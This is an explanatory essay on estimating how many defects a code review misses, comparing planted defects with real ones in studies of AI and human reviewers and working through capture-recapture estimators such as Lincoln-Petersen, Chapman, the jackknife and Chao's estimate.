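Even among automatic methods, results on artificial defects can be a poor guide to results on real ones. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. According to *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021), the fuzzer QSYM detected 82 times more synthetic defects than the older fuzzer AFL on LAVA-M, a standard test set, but only 26% of the real defects in a suite assembled by Google. An estimate of QSYM's catch rate from the synthetic set would have been badly misleading. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* that nobody had previously explored such differences on a large scale. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, which took more than 80 years of computing time.

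The most direct evidence about readers comes from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tested twelve AI models on digital circuit designs written in Verilog. Each model read a specification and one module, without running anything, and judged whether the module was correct. For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a mutant of the correct module and a module with a real defect, which a language model had produced while trying to write the module properly. The models missed the real defect in 28 of 504 judgments and the mutant in 9 of 504. Ten of the twelve models did better on the mutants.

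The catch rates are 94.4% for real defects and 98.2% for mutants, so an estimate that used the mutants as planted defects would put the total at about 485 instead of 504. That is only 4% low, but it implies about 9 missed defects, roughly a third of the actual 28.

Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a defect written by a language model is part of code that the model generated to look right. That seems plausible, and the difference would probably affect human readers too, though the study didn't test them. The models gave a verdict on a whole module, so they could be right by accident. In an audit of a larger set of modules with real defects, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts cited the actual defect. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the defective modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. A team that used verdicts like these would overestimate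 the catch rate, for the same reason that vague comments inflate the count of planted defects found.

Six of the original 120 "buggy" modules in this study turned out to be equivalent to the correct ones and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation software. Those six accounted for half of all the misses before Mahmud removed them, so any planted defect that nobody finds is worth checking by hand.

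A defect's location may affect how hard it is to find as much as its type does. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five AI models on 100 code changes with defects introduced by mechanical edits and 50 real pull requests that repaired defects. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of defects caught with the share of comments that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.847 on the artificial defects and 0.066 on the real ones.

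Planted defects may still be useful despite this result, because the comparison can't separate the origin of a defect from the amount of text around it. The artificial changes had a median of 5 lines and the real ones 117, and the models did much worse on long changes generally. The researchers' script also marked as defects whatever lines the repair had removed or altered, and some of those may have been ordinary tidying. The result does suggest that anyone planting defects should put them in the full change that reviewers will read, since performance on five-line exercises is a poor guide to performance on a long pull request.

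### Reusing the project's past defects

The third source of planted defects is the project's own history. The most literal method is to reverse an old repair. Just and colleagues recreated their real defects by taking the corrected code and undoing the part of the change that fixed the problem. Another method is to copy the pattern of an old defect. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* describes this as finding places in a program where a known kind of mistake could occur and making the change there. Copying the pattern avoids the risk that a reviewer may remember the original defect or find its repair in the file's history.

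Past defects are appealing as seeds because programmers really made them. But a project's defect tracker lists only defects that someone found, so a sample from it is probably easier to find than the code's defects as a whole, and the estimate of missed defects will be too low.

Preparing the defects for use tends to narrow the sample further. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as repairs. They kept 836 after dropping those that would not compile, 437 after dropping those whose defects no test could reproduce, and 357 after dropping those they couldn't separate from unrelated changes. A defect that appears only intermittently had little chance of being kept.

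Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench*, a set of real defects for testing AI reviewers, but filtered it in a way that is worse for estimating missed defects. They traced each defect to the pull request that introduced it and discarded defects that spanned more than one. They also discarded any defect that a language model judged a reviewer could not reasonably have detected in the original review. This is sensible for a benchmark, because it would be unfair to penalise a reviewer for missing something no reviewer could see. But those defects are still in the code, so an estimate of missed defects needs to count them.

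A better sample includes defects that an earlier review missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses real defects, some caught by the original review and some missed, and checks whether an AI reviewer can identify each one in the pull request that introduced it. A team can do the same with its own records. If past reviews found 60 of the 100 defects that the team now knows about, 60% of the planted defects should be of the kind that review caught and 40% of the kind it missed. Using only the first kind would make the estimate of missed defects too low, and using only the second would make it too high. The mixed sample still excludes undiscovered defects, so it is probably too easy, but much less so than a sample of only defects caught in review.

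### Asking a language model to write them

Language models have made planting defects much faster. In *BugGen*, Jasper, Luu and colleagues (2025) used a group of cooperating models to plant defects in circuit designs and produced 17.7 validated defects an hour, more than five times the speed of a typical expert. At that rate, the 40 defects needed for a reasonably precise estimate would take a little over two hours. They would take an expert more than eleven, which is hardly practical for each review.

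Defects written by a model vary in realism. *BuggyMLE* (2026) contains defects that a model injected into machine learning code, each scored for realism from 1 to 5. Those that score 1 are open sabotage, with invented comments to justify them. Those that score 2 or 3 use a genuine technique in the wrong place, such as shuffling the inputs but not their labels, and a careful reviewer would flag them. Those that score 4 or 5 resemble honest mistakes, such as treating the positions that a sorting function returns as ranks. A planter who accepts whatever the model produces will get a mixture, and the defects that score 1 will raise the catch rate.

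People seem to deal with injected defects more easily than natural ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students wrote prompts for a language model, which wrote programs. Students received programs that failed hidden tests unchanged, while the model added a defect to those that passed before students received them. On the first attempt of each session, students dealt successfully with 90% of the injected defects and 51% of the natural ones. When they edited the code by hand, the median change was 4 characters for an injected defect and 24 for a natural one.

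The students could see that tests had failed and were repairing a defect they knew existed, so this result does not measure defect finding. Pădurean and colleagues also do not interpret the gap as a difference in difficulty, because the system injected defects only when the model had already solved the task. The natural defects came from cases where the student's prompt was unclear or the task was hard for the model. That caveat is fair, but the same selection happens whenever someone plants defects in correct code. An injected defect is typically a small error in a program that otherwise works, while many real defects come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole program.

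In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to get more natural defects by collecting ones that an AI coding agent introduced without being told to. They had the agent add a new feature to an existing program and kept the result if it broke the program's existing tests. For comparison, they also told the agent to insert defects. They then measured how often three models could repair each kind, along with defects from two existing collections, one human-made and one synthetic.

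| Origin of the defect | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made, from past changes | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
| Synthetic, from rules and model rewrites | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Deliberately inserted by an agent | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| Accidentally introduced by an agent | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 repaired accidental defects less often than deliberate ones, by 13 and 14 percentage points respectively, while GPT-4o repaired deliberate ones less often. The order of difficulty therefore varies even among models doing the same task, and a set of planted defects that suits one reviewer may not suit another. These are again repair rates for agents that had a description of the problem. If detection rates followed the same pattern, using deliberate defects to estimate accidental ones would give totals about a quarter too low with Claude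 Sonnet 4 as the reviewer.

The changes containing accidental defects averaged 4.2 files and 416 added lines, against 1.3 files and 12 lines for the deliberate ones. This gap in size probably explains much of the difference. It is also a reason to take the method seriously for reviews of AI-written code, where real defects come in large changes too.

However, Sonwane and colleagues kept only defects that broke existing tests, which is a drawback for review. In most teams, code has to pass the existing tests before anyone reviews it, so reviewers face only the real defects that the tests missed. Defects that break the tests may be easier to notice. A planter can run the existing tests on the planted copy and discard every defect they expose.

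The evidence on readers and repairers is fairly thin and comes mostly from AI models and students. Apart from GPT-4o's results, though, it mostly agrees with Musa, and the main experiment that disagrees used defects selected for difficulty. Unless a team has its own contrary evidence, it should assume that its planted defects are somewhat too easy to find and treat its estimate of missed defects as a minimum.

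### The argument over Qodo's benchmark

*How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes how Qodo, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, used planted defects to compare its product with seven competitors. Its researchers chose 100 merged pull requests from open-source projects, none of them later reverted or immediately fixed. A language model then inserted problems into them, and a final check added any naturally occurring problems it found, for a total of 580 issues. Qodo's product had the highest F1 score, 60.1%.

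Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, objects that there is no evidence that the defects Qodo inserted match real ones in distribution or subtlety. Jai also complains that nobody can reproduce the scores because Qodo didn't publish the list of inserted defects. These objections come from DeepSource, a competitor that admits its interest and has its own benchmark of 165 real security vulnerabilities.

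Jai is right that Qodo has not shown that the planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. That would invalidate an estimate of missed defects. But Qodo only wanted to rank products, and the ranking still holds if planted defects are easier to find by about the same amount for every product. This condition can fail, as it did when QSYM performed far better than AFL on synthetic defects but had little success on real ones.

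A more basic problem with reading 60.1% as even a rough catch rate for defects is that at most 300 of the 580 issues are planted functional defects, since the model inserted only one to three into each pull request. Most of the others are violations of the project's coding rules, which the model inserted without changing what the program did. These generally aren't defects, and a reviewer could score well by knowing the house style.

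DeepSource's alternative has the same weakness as any set of past defects, because somebody had already found all 165 vulnerabilities. It also leaves out files of 1,000 lines or more. Using real defects doesn't guarantee consistent results either. Jai reports that Greptile, another vendor, measured its own catch rate as 82% on 50 pull requests with real defects from five projects, and that a competitor, Augment Code, measured Greptile's rate as 45% on the same projects. The two vendors presumably used different rules for what counts as a catch. A team also has to settle those rules before it plants any defects.

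### Checks to run

To match the planted defects to real ones, the team first sorts the project's known defects from the past year, including those that escaped review, into a handful of types such as wrong conditions, missing checks and misuse of another module. It then plants defects in the same proportions, in changes of normal length. Someone confirms that each planted defect makes the program misbehave and that the existing tests don't expose it.

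Matching difficulty takes more work, because judging it at sight is unreliable. A few colleagues who won't take part in the real review can each read the planted copy separately, and the planter can record what share of them found each defect. If the team has old reviews in which several people read the same code, it can work out the same shares for real defects, counting an escaped defect as found by nobody. If most of the planted defects were found by every trial reader, while most real defects in the old reviews were found by one reader or none, the planted set is too easy. It's better to write some harder defects than to discard every easy one, since heavy filtering can leave a set that is harder to detect than real defects, as happened with the hand-planted defects that Andrews and colleagues used.

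Another safeguard is to make a separate estimate for each category of defect, because detection rates can differ widely. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI reviewers caught on average 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but 51.5% of logic errors. About a third of the logic errors came from one difficult project, which explains part of the gap, but every reviewer also found logic errors harder outside that project. If someone planted only memory-safety flaws and used their detection rate to estimate the number of logic errors, the estimated total would be about 30% too low, and the estimated number of missed logic errors would be about 40% of the actual number.

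Suppose reviewers find 18 real defects in a module: 12 slips, such as a wrong constant, and 6 logic errors. They also find 24 of 30 planted slips and 3 of 10 planted logic errors. Pooling the two categories gives an estimate of 18 × 40/27, or about 27 real defects. Estimating them separately gives 12 × 30/24, or 15 slips, and 6 × 10/3, or 20 logic errors, for a total of 35. The pooled estimate is too low because slips, which are easier to find, make up a larger share of the planted defects than of the real ones. Rudner points out that with separate estimates, these proportions don't have to match. The planted defects only need to be as hard to find as the real ones within each category.

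Splitting defects into categories makes the estimates less precise. If reviewers had found 2 of the 10 planted logic errors instead of 3, the estimated total would have been 45, and with 4 it would have been 30. Rudner warns that the numbers in each category may be too small, and a single review can usually support only two or three categories. If reviewers find no defects in one category, there is no estimate for it, and Rudner suggests scaling up from the others. In the example with 2,000 defects, the easy category alone gives 480 × 60/24, or 1,200. If easy defects make up 60% of the program's total, the total is 1,200/0.6, or 2,000 again. That works only if the 60% is right, and the records it would come from usually have too few hard defects.

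The last check takes months, but it is the only one that uses the real defects in the reviewed code. The team compares each estimate with the defects that later come to light. Suppose that in reviews of ten modules, people caught 60% of the planted defects and found 90 real ones. The estimated total is then 150 real defects, 60 of them missed. A year later, 110 defects that the reviews missed have come to light. The true total is therefore at least 200, the real catch rate was at most 45%, and the ratio of the real catch rate to the planted one is at most 0.75. The planted defects were too easy to find, so until the team has harder ones, it should multiply its estimates by at least 1.33.

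This check can show that an estimate was too low, but not that it was too high. If only 20 defects had escaped after a year, the estimate of 60 might have been too high, or another 40 might still be in code that customers rarely run. In either case, the types of escaped defects can guide what to plant next. If half of them are omitted checks and the planter has never planted one, the next set of planted defects should include some.

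## Estimating missed defects from the overlap between reviewers

Writing planted defects that are as hard to find as real ones takes a lot of work. A team can avoid it by using real defects instead, which only requires having two reviewers work separately and comparing their findings.

Estimating missed defects from the overlap between reviewers is nearly as old an idea as error seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* credits it to M. Hyman, who first described it in an internal memorandum, as Mills did with seeding. In 1973 Basin proposed a version for testing, in which the defects found by one tester served as the marked defects for the other. Rudner points out that the arithmetic is the same for seeding and overlap if all defects are equally easy to find.

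Using a second reader instead of planting defects avoids the work of inventing them, guarding the record of them and removing them afterwards. The second reader also finds real defects that the first one missed, whereas catching a planted defect doesn't help the author. In Rudner's design for a program with about 150 defects, the only extra work she attributes to the estimate is finding about 13 defects twice.

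Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date the method's first use in inspections to 1992, when Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied it to design documents. It fitted easily because inspectors already prepared alone before the meeting, so their separate lists only had to be kept. Briand and colleagues recount that most of the 13 inspections Eick's group reported found between 20 and 50 defects. Nobody knew the true totals, so the group asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is weak support, since the inspectors' impressions couldn't reflect defects that nobody had noticed.

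### Collecting the lists

Every reader reads all of the same version of the code, and the author repairs nothing until the last reader has finished. Suppose a module holds 40 defects and each of two readers catches half. If the author repairs 8 of reader A's 20 findings before reader B starts, B finds 6 of the remaining 12 and 10 of the 20 that A missed. The overlap is then 6 instead of 10, and the method estimates about 53 defects instead of 40.

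The readers don't discuss the code or see each other's comments. Pull request platforms usually show comments to everybody as they arrive, so readers should send their lists to a coordinator or hold their comments back as drafts. The coordinator then builds one table, with a row for each defect and a column for each reader:

| Defect | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Reader D | Readers who found it |
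|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop reads one record too many | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| No check for an empty file | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong constant in tax rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Measuring the overlap between readers takes judgment in two places. First, the coordinator has to merge reports of the same defect, which readers may describe differently or place in different parts of the document. In the NASA experiments whose data Briand and colleagues analysed, two people went through the lists together to do this. Second, the coordinator has to remove false alarms, which are reports of things that aren't defects. It is better to judge each report without knowing how many readers made it, because reports from only one person are easier to dismiss and have a large effect on the estimate.

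The last two steps are to estimate the total from the table and to subtract the number of different defects that the readers found.

### The two-reader estimate

Call the number of defects present N, and suppose reader A catches a share p₁ of them and reader B a share p₂. A's list then holds about N × p₁ defects and B's about N × p₂. If all defects are equally hard to find and the readers work independently, B finds the same share of A's list as of the whole module. The number of defects on both lists is therefore about N × p₁ × p₂. Call the lengths of the two lists n₁ and n₂ and the overlap m. Multiplying the lengths and dividing by the overlap cancels both catch rates:

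$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} \approx \frac{(N p_1)(N p_2)}{N p_1 p_2} = N$$

Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require knowing how good either reader is. In a blog post about the formula, Cook simulated two testers with a 30% and a 40% chance, respectively, of finding each of 100 defects. Together, such testers would find about 58. The estimates were off from the true 100 by about 16 on average, some too high and some too low.

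*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* applies the formula to the same hypothetical product as before. McConnell splits the defect reports into two pools, for example by dividing the test team in half. One pool has 400 defects, the other has 350, and 150 are in both. The estimated total is 400 × 350 / 150, or 933. The testers have found 400 + 350 − 150 = 600 different defects, so about 333 remain. McConnell says the split can be arbitrary, provided that each pool operates independently and covers the whole product. If half the team tested only the reports module and the other half only the billing module, the pools would hardly overlap and the estimate would be much too high.

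The number remaining also has a formula of its own, which El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive from a two-by-two table:

$$\text{missed} = \frac{(\text{found only by A}) \times (\text{found only by B})}{\text{found by both}}$$

McConnell's figures again give about 333 (250 × 200 / 150). This form makes it easier to see that the estimate of remaining defects is low when each reader found few defects that the other missed.

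Chance makes this estimate uncertain too, and the urn calculation for planted defects gives its limits if A's findings are the red balls. For two lists of 20 that share 10, the estimate is 40, with 95% limits of 31 and 65. The readers found 30 different defects, so the limits on the number they missed are 1 and 35. This range is much narrower than the 3 to 97 from ten planted defects, because the overlap was 10, while reviewers found only 5 of the planted defects in that example.

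A third reader narrows the range further. Three readers form three pairs, and Rudner averages the pairs' overlaps. For one pair of testers who find 25 defects each and share 7, her 90% limits on the total number of defects are 62 and 148. For three pairs whose overlaps are 4, 11 and 6, which average 7, the limits are 70 and 120. Rudner acknowledges that the pairs share members and so are not fully independent, which means the true range is probably somewhat wider.

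### Chapman's correction

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is too high on average in small samples, for the same reason as the plain ratio in error seeding. Chapman's correction, from wildlife statistics, is the one that Rudner uses for planted defects:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

For McConnell's pools, Chapman's formula gives 931 instead of 933. The correction matters more in a single review. If two lists of 15 and 20 defects share only 3, the plain formula gives 100 and Chapman's gives 83. If the lists share no defects, the plain formula divides by zero, while Chapman's gives 335. The 335 is not a reliable estimate, but an empty overlap between lists of that length suggests that many defects remain or that the reviewers were looking for different things.

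### What a wrong merge does

The two lists of 20 with 10 in common imply 40 defects in all and 10 missed. If the coordinator fails to match the reports of three shared defects, the overlap falls to 7, the estimated total rises to about 57, and the number of different defects found appears to be 33. The estimate of missed defects then rises from 10 to about 24. If the coordinator instead merges three pairs of reports that describe different defects, the overlap rises to 13 and the estimate of missed defects falls to about 4.

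It is often unclear whether two reports on the same line of code describe the same defect. For example, "no null check here" may or may not refer to the same defect as "crashes if the customer has no address". A coordinator who decides three such cases differently can move the estimate from 4 to 24. A workable rule is that two reports concern the same defect if one repair would fix both. Where the coordinator still can't decide, it is worth computing the estimate both ways.

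False alarms shift the result less, and the direction depends on who raised them. Four false alarms on A's list alone raise the estimate of missed defects from 10 to 14. If A and B both raise the same four, the overlap grows too, and the estimate falls from 10 to about 7.

### Four models of readers and defects

The two-reader formula lets readers differ in skill but treats all defects as equally hard to find. Wildlife statisticians sorted such assumptions into a family of models, set out in full in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations* (Otis, Burnham and colleagues, 1978). In the models' names, the subscript t stands for time, since the chance of catching an animal varies between trapping days, for example with the weather. In a review, each reader takes the place of a trapping day, so t means that readers differ in skill. The subscript h stands for heterogeneity,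 which in a review means that some defects are harder to find than others.

| Model | Readers | Defects | Usual estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Equally skilled | Equally hard | Maximum likelihood |
| Mt | Differ in skill | Equally hard | Lincoln-Petersen, Chapman, maximum likelihood |
| Mh | Equally skilled | Differ in difficulty | Jackknife, Chao |
| Mth | Differ in skill | Differ in difficulty | Another estimator by Chao |

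Otis and colleagues also model animals that begin to seek out or avoid baited traps after their first capture. Briand and colleagues leave these models out because the calculations depend on the order of the captures, and reviewers have no natural order.

M0 is the simplest model but rarely a sensible choice. It assumes that the two readers are equally skilled, so it uses the average of their catch rates for both, and the estimate becomes (n₁ + n₂)² / 4m. If the readers differ in skill, this estimate is too high. Suppose a module has 60 defects, and one reader finds 30 of them (n₁), the other finds 10 (n₂), and 5 are on both lists (m). The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 60 and the M0 estimate is 80.

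Mt extends to any number of readers. A defect goes unreported only if every reader misses it, so the share of defects that nobody found should equal the product of the shares that each reader missed. With D different defects found and k readers, that gives

$$1 - \frac{D}{N} = \left(1-\frac{n_1}{N}\right)\left(1-\frac{n_2}{N}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{n_k}{N}\right)$$

For two reviewers, the solution is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. For more than two, a spreadsheet can easily find N, the total number of defects, by trying values until the two sides of the equation are equal.

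Mth multiplies a reader's skill by a defect's ease of detection to get the chance that the reader finds it, so a reader with a skill of 0.8 has a 40% chance of finding a defect rated 0.5. It seems the most realistic of the four models, but it can't represent specialists, because a more skilled reader is better at finding every kind of defect. Otis and colleagues knew of no satisfactory estimator for it in 1978. Chao and colleagues later supplied three, but El-Emam and Laitenberger warn that the one implemented in the software most studies used always fails with two readers, because it divides by zero.

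The models can also be applied to defects found by testing rather than by reading documents. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies them to crowdtesting, in which many outside workers test a product and send in reports. It treats each batch of incoming reports as one capture.

### The jackknife and Chao's estimate

Suppose four readers review a design document and each finds 11 defects. The merged list has 24 different defects. Of these, 12 were each found by only one reader, 6 by two, 4 by three, and 2 by all four.

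Model Mt puts the total at about 28, so about 4 defects remain. A look at the pattern gives some reason to doubt it. If the document held 28 equally hard defects and each reader caught 40% of them, the counts should look like the right-hand column:

| Number of readers who found the defect | Defects in the review | Expected under Mt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 9.6 |
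| 0 | unknown | 3.6 |

The review has more defects with one finder and more with four than Mt predicts, and fewer with two. Numbers this small could differ by chance, but a mixture of easy and hard defects would produce this pattern, so it makes sense to use an estimator for Mh.

Most evaluations recommend the jackknife estimator, according to Ahrefors and colleagues. Burnham and Overton introduced it in *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary*. It measures how much each reader added by removing the four readers one at a time. Each removal loses the defects that only that reader found. Since 12 defects have a single finder, the four removals lose 12 defects in total, or 3 on average. Three readers would therefore have found about 21 defects, compared with the 24 that four readers found.

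The jackknife assumes that the number still missing shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of readers. If it is B/3 with three readers and B/4 with four, the difference is B/12. That difference is 3, so B is 36, and four readers are still missing 9 defects. The estimate is 24 + 9, or 33. In general, with f₁ for the number of defects that exactly one reader found,

$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{k-1}{k} \times f_1$$

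This is the first-order jackknife. Higher orders use a more flexible assumption about how the shortfall shrinks, and usually give larger totals. The second-order version gives 37 for the same review. Burnham and Overton supplied a statistical test for choosing the order, but the choice can change the estimate considerably. Otis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Carothers counted taxis in Edinburgh from the street for ten days. He saw 283 of the city's 420 taxis. The first-order estimate was 411, the second-order 467 and the fifth-order 540. The recommended procedure gave 471.

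Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, uses the defects that exactly two readers found as well. Write f₂ for their number:

$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

For the four readers, this gives 24 + 144/12, or 36. The formula follows if many readers each have a small chance of finding any given defect, and λ of them find it on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, the numbers of defects with zero, one and two finders are then in the proportions 1 to λ to λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, the number of defects nobody found. If λ differs between defects, the true number of unfound defects is larger than the formula's answer. Chao therefore calls the result a lower bound, although she also finds that it works well as an estimate.

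Her method was meant for populations in which each animal has a low chance of capture, typically 5% or 10% on any day in her simulations, and she recommends at least five samples. She warns that it fails when catch rates are high. Four readers who each catch a third or more of the defects do not meet these conditions. For k readers, the exact calculation multiplies the added term by (k − 1)/k, which lowers Chao's estimate for the four readers from 36 to 33, the same as the jackknife. The two estimates agree only because f₁ is twice f₂ here.

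Both estimates depend heavily on the number of defects found by only one reviewer, which is also the count most exposed to merging errors. If the coordinator fails to merge the two reports of one of the six defects found by two reviewers, that defect is counted as two defects with one finder each. The jackknife estimate then rises from 33 to about 36, and the unadjusted Chao estimate from 36 to about 45. Three undetected false alarms, each from a different defect report by a single reviewer, would instead raise the original estimates to 38 and 46.

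### Why unequal difficulty hides misses

Suppose a module has 100 defects, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each of two readers has an 80% chance of finding any given easy defect and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each reader finds 40 easy defects and 5 hard ones, or 45 in all. The two readers' lists share an average of 32 easy defects and 0.5 hard ones, for an overlap of 32.5.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The readers have found 57 or 58 different defects, so the estimate implies that about 5 remain. About 42 actually remain, nearly all of them hard to find.

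The estimate is too low because A's list is not a representative sample of the module's defects. Almost nine tenths of the defects on it are easy, so B finds 72% of the list but only 45% of all the defects. The readers never spoke to each other, but their lists overlap heavily because the same defects are easy for both, and the formula gives a lower estimate when the overlap is larger.

The size of the error follows from how much the catch rates vary. Take the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the defects' catch rates divided by their average, and call it c. For two readers who find the same defects easy and the same ones hard, the estimate is about

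$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + c^2}$$

In the example, c is 0.78 and the estimate is 62% of the true number. El-Emam and Laitenberger built their simulated modules of 30 defects from mixtures of hard and easy defects. In one, a third of the defects are hard, with a difficulty rating of 0.1, and the rest are easy, with a rating of 0.9. The formula implies an estimate of about 22 for that module, and about 15 if two thirds are hard. With ratings of 0.4 and 0.6, the estimate is 29. Unequal difficulty has little effect on the estimate until some defects are nearly impossible for any reviewer to find.

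An extreme case can easily occur by accident when two reviewers run out of time and both stop halfway through a module with 40 defects. If the half they read contains 20 defects and each reviewer finds 10, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 20. They have found 15 different defects between them, so 5 seem to remain, when 25 actually do. Otis and colleagues describe animals that hardly ever enter a trap as nearly "invisible" to any method based on marking, and the defects in the unread half are invisible to the overlap estimate in the same way.

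Adding readers improves the estimate only if the estimator also changes. In the example with 100 defects, four readers would find about 67. Model Mt then estimates a total of 68, suggesting that 1 defect remains when 33 do. The first-order jackknife and Chao's estimator, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, both give about 79, suggesting that 12 remain. That is much better, but still only about a third of the true number. Chao's estimator did well on an easier case, the 135 rabbits that Edwards and Eberhardt penned in a four-acre enclosure. After 18 nights of trapping, it gave 134, while a standard estimate that assumed equal chances of capture gave 96.

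Results from two readers aren't enough even to detect the problem. They give three counts (defects found by A alone, by B alone and by both), and Mt has three unknowns (the total number of defects and the two catch rates). Mt can therefore fit almost any result exactly, which leaves no data to test the model. With three or more readers, the counts of defects found by one, two and three readers can reveal a mixture, as they did for the four readers above.

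Sorting defects into types and estimating each type separately, as Rudner suggests for planted defects, reduces the error if the defects within a type are about equally hard to find. In a simulation, Vander Wiel and Votta found that this kind of grouping improved Mt. But in the module with 100 defects, even a perfect division into easy and hard would reliably correct only the easy group's estimate, which is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. In the hard group, each reader finds about 5 defects, and about 60% of the time the two lists share no defects, so the plain formula gives no estimate.

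### Readers who specialise, and readers who talk

The formula can overestimate missed defects when the two readers have different strengths. Suppose half of the 100 defects are security flaws and half are logic errors. Reader A catches 80% of the security flaws and 10% of the logic errors, and reader B does the reverse. Each again finds 45, but the overlap is only 8 because defects that are easy for one reader are hard for the other. The estimated total is 45 × 45 / 8, or about 253. The readers found 82 defects between them, so the formula implies that they missed 171, when they actually missed 18.

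Rudner describes readers like these as "fishing in different waters". Many teams do this on purpose by giving one person a security checklist and another a performance checklist, or by asking each to read from the viewpoint of a different user of the document. This is a good way to find defects, but it makes the overall overlap useless for estimating how many remain. Separate estimates for each type of defect work well here, since a coordinator can usually tell a security flaw from a logic error, though not an easy defect from a hard one. A finds 40 of the security flaws, B finds 5 and they share 4, which gives an estimate of 40 × 5 / 4 = 50. The estimate for logic errors is also 50.

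Real reviews probably contain some of both effects, since readers agree about obvious defects but also have their own habits. The two errors partly cancel, but it would be unwise to rely on this because the result doesn't show which error was larger.

Conversation between reviewers can also push the estimate in either direction. In the earlier example, a module has 40 defects and the two lists of 20 share 10. If A mentions five findings that B had missed, and B adds them, the lists have 20 and 25 defects with 15 in common. The estimate falls to 33, and only 3 defects seem to remain instead of 10. On a pull request, B is more likely to see A's comments and not repeat them. If B leaves out 8 of the 10 shared defects, the lists have 20 and 12 with 2 in common, and the estimate rises to 120. One suggestion in the discussion under Cook's post is to have reviewers start by working separately for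 a short time, compare lists, make the estimate and then work together as usual.

El-Emam and Laitenberger's table offers a way to express all of these cases in one number, the odds ratio. It compares B's odds of finding a defect that A found with B's odds of finding one that A missed. For independent readers and equally hard defects it is 1. Otherwise the number of missed defects is

$$\text{missed} = \alpha \times \frac{(\text{found only by A}) \times (\text{found only by B})}{\text{found by both}}$$

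where α is the odds ratio. In the module with easy and hard defects it is about 9, and in the one with two specialists it is about 0.1. Nobody can calculate it from a two-person review, because it depends on the number of defects that both readers missed. But a team can try several values. For McConnell's pools, the estimate of 333 remaining defects becomes 667 if α is 2 and 167 if it is 0.5. If the decision would be the same at all three figures, the team doesn't need to know which is right.

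Some models estimate the dependence between inspectors. In 1997, Ebrahimi extended Mt to cover inspectors who collaborate, and so find more of the same defects than chance would produce, or who specialise, and so find fewer. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) bases its estimate on the correlations between every pair of inspectors, and reports that this gave better results in a numerical analysis than models that assume independence. Dependence is an even greater concern with AI reviewers, which may miss the same defects without communicating. Models that estimate dependence can be fitted only to reported defects, so they have to assume that the same pattern holds among unreported ones.

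## How accurate the overlap estimates proved in experiments

When four reviewers find 24 distinct defects between them, different capture-recapture models can estimate the total at 28, 33 or 37. To find out which estimate was closest, researchers had to test the models on material whose defects they already knew. Eick's group couldn't do this in its design reviews at Bell Labs, where the only check was the inspectors' intuition.

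### Simulated reviews and spelling mistakes

Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta, two of Eick's co-authors, simulated reviews on a computer so that they would know the true number of defects. In 1993 they compared Mt, the model for readers of unequal skill, with the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Mt did better. Its estimates were generally too low, but the jackknife's tended to be far too high. Mt improved when they grouped defects of similar difficulty.

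A simulation's results depend on the catch rates and defect counts its designers choose. When Briand and colleagues later tried the jackknife on real reviews, they did not see the severe overestimates found in simulation. They suggest that real reviews involve fewer defects than the simulations and depart further from the models' assumptions.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) grouped defects by how many readers found them, because the true difficulty of each defect is known only in a simulation. Their readers searched a text containing 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. Under one rule, they separated the errors found by more than 40% of readers from the rest, applied Mt to each class, and added the results. Under the other, they separated the errors found by exactly one reader from the rest. Without grouping,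 the estimate was too low. The 40% rule raised it, but not enough, and the single-finder rule made it too high.

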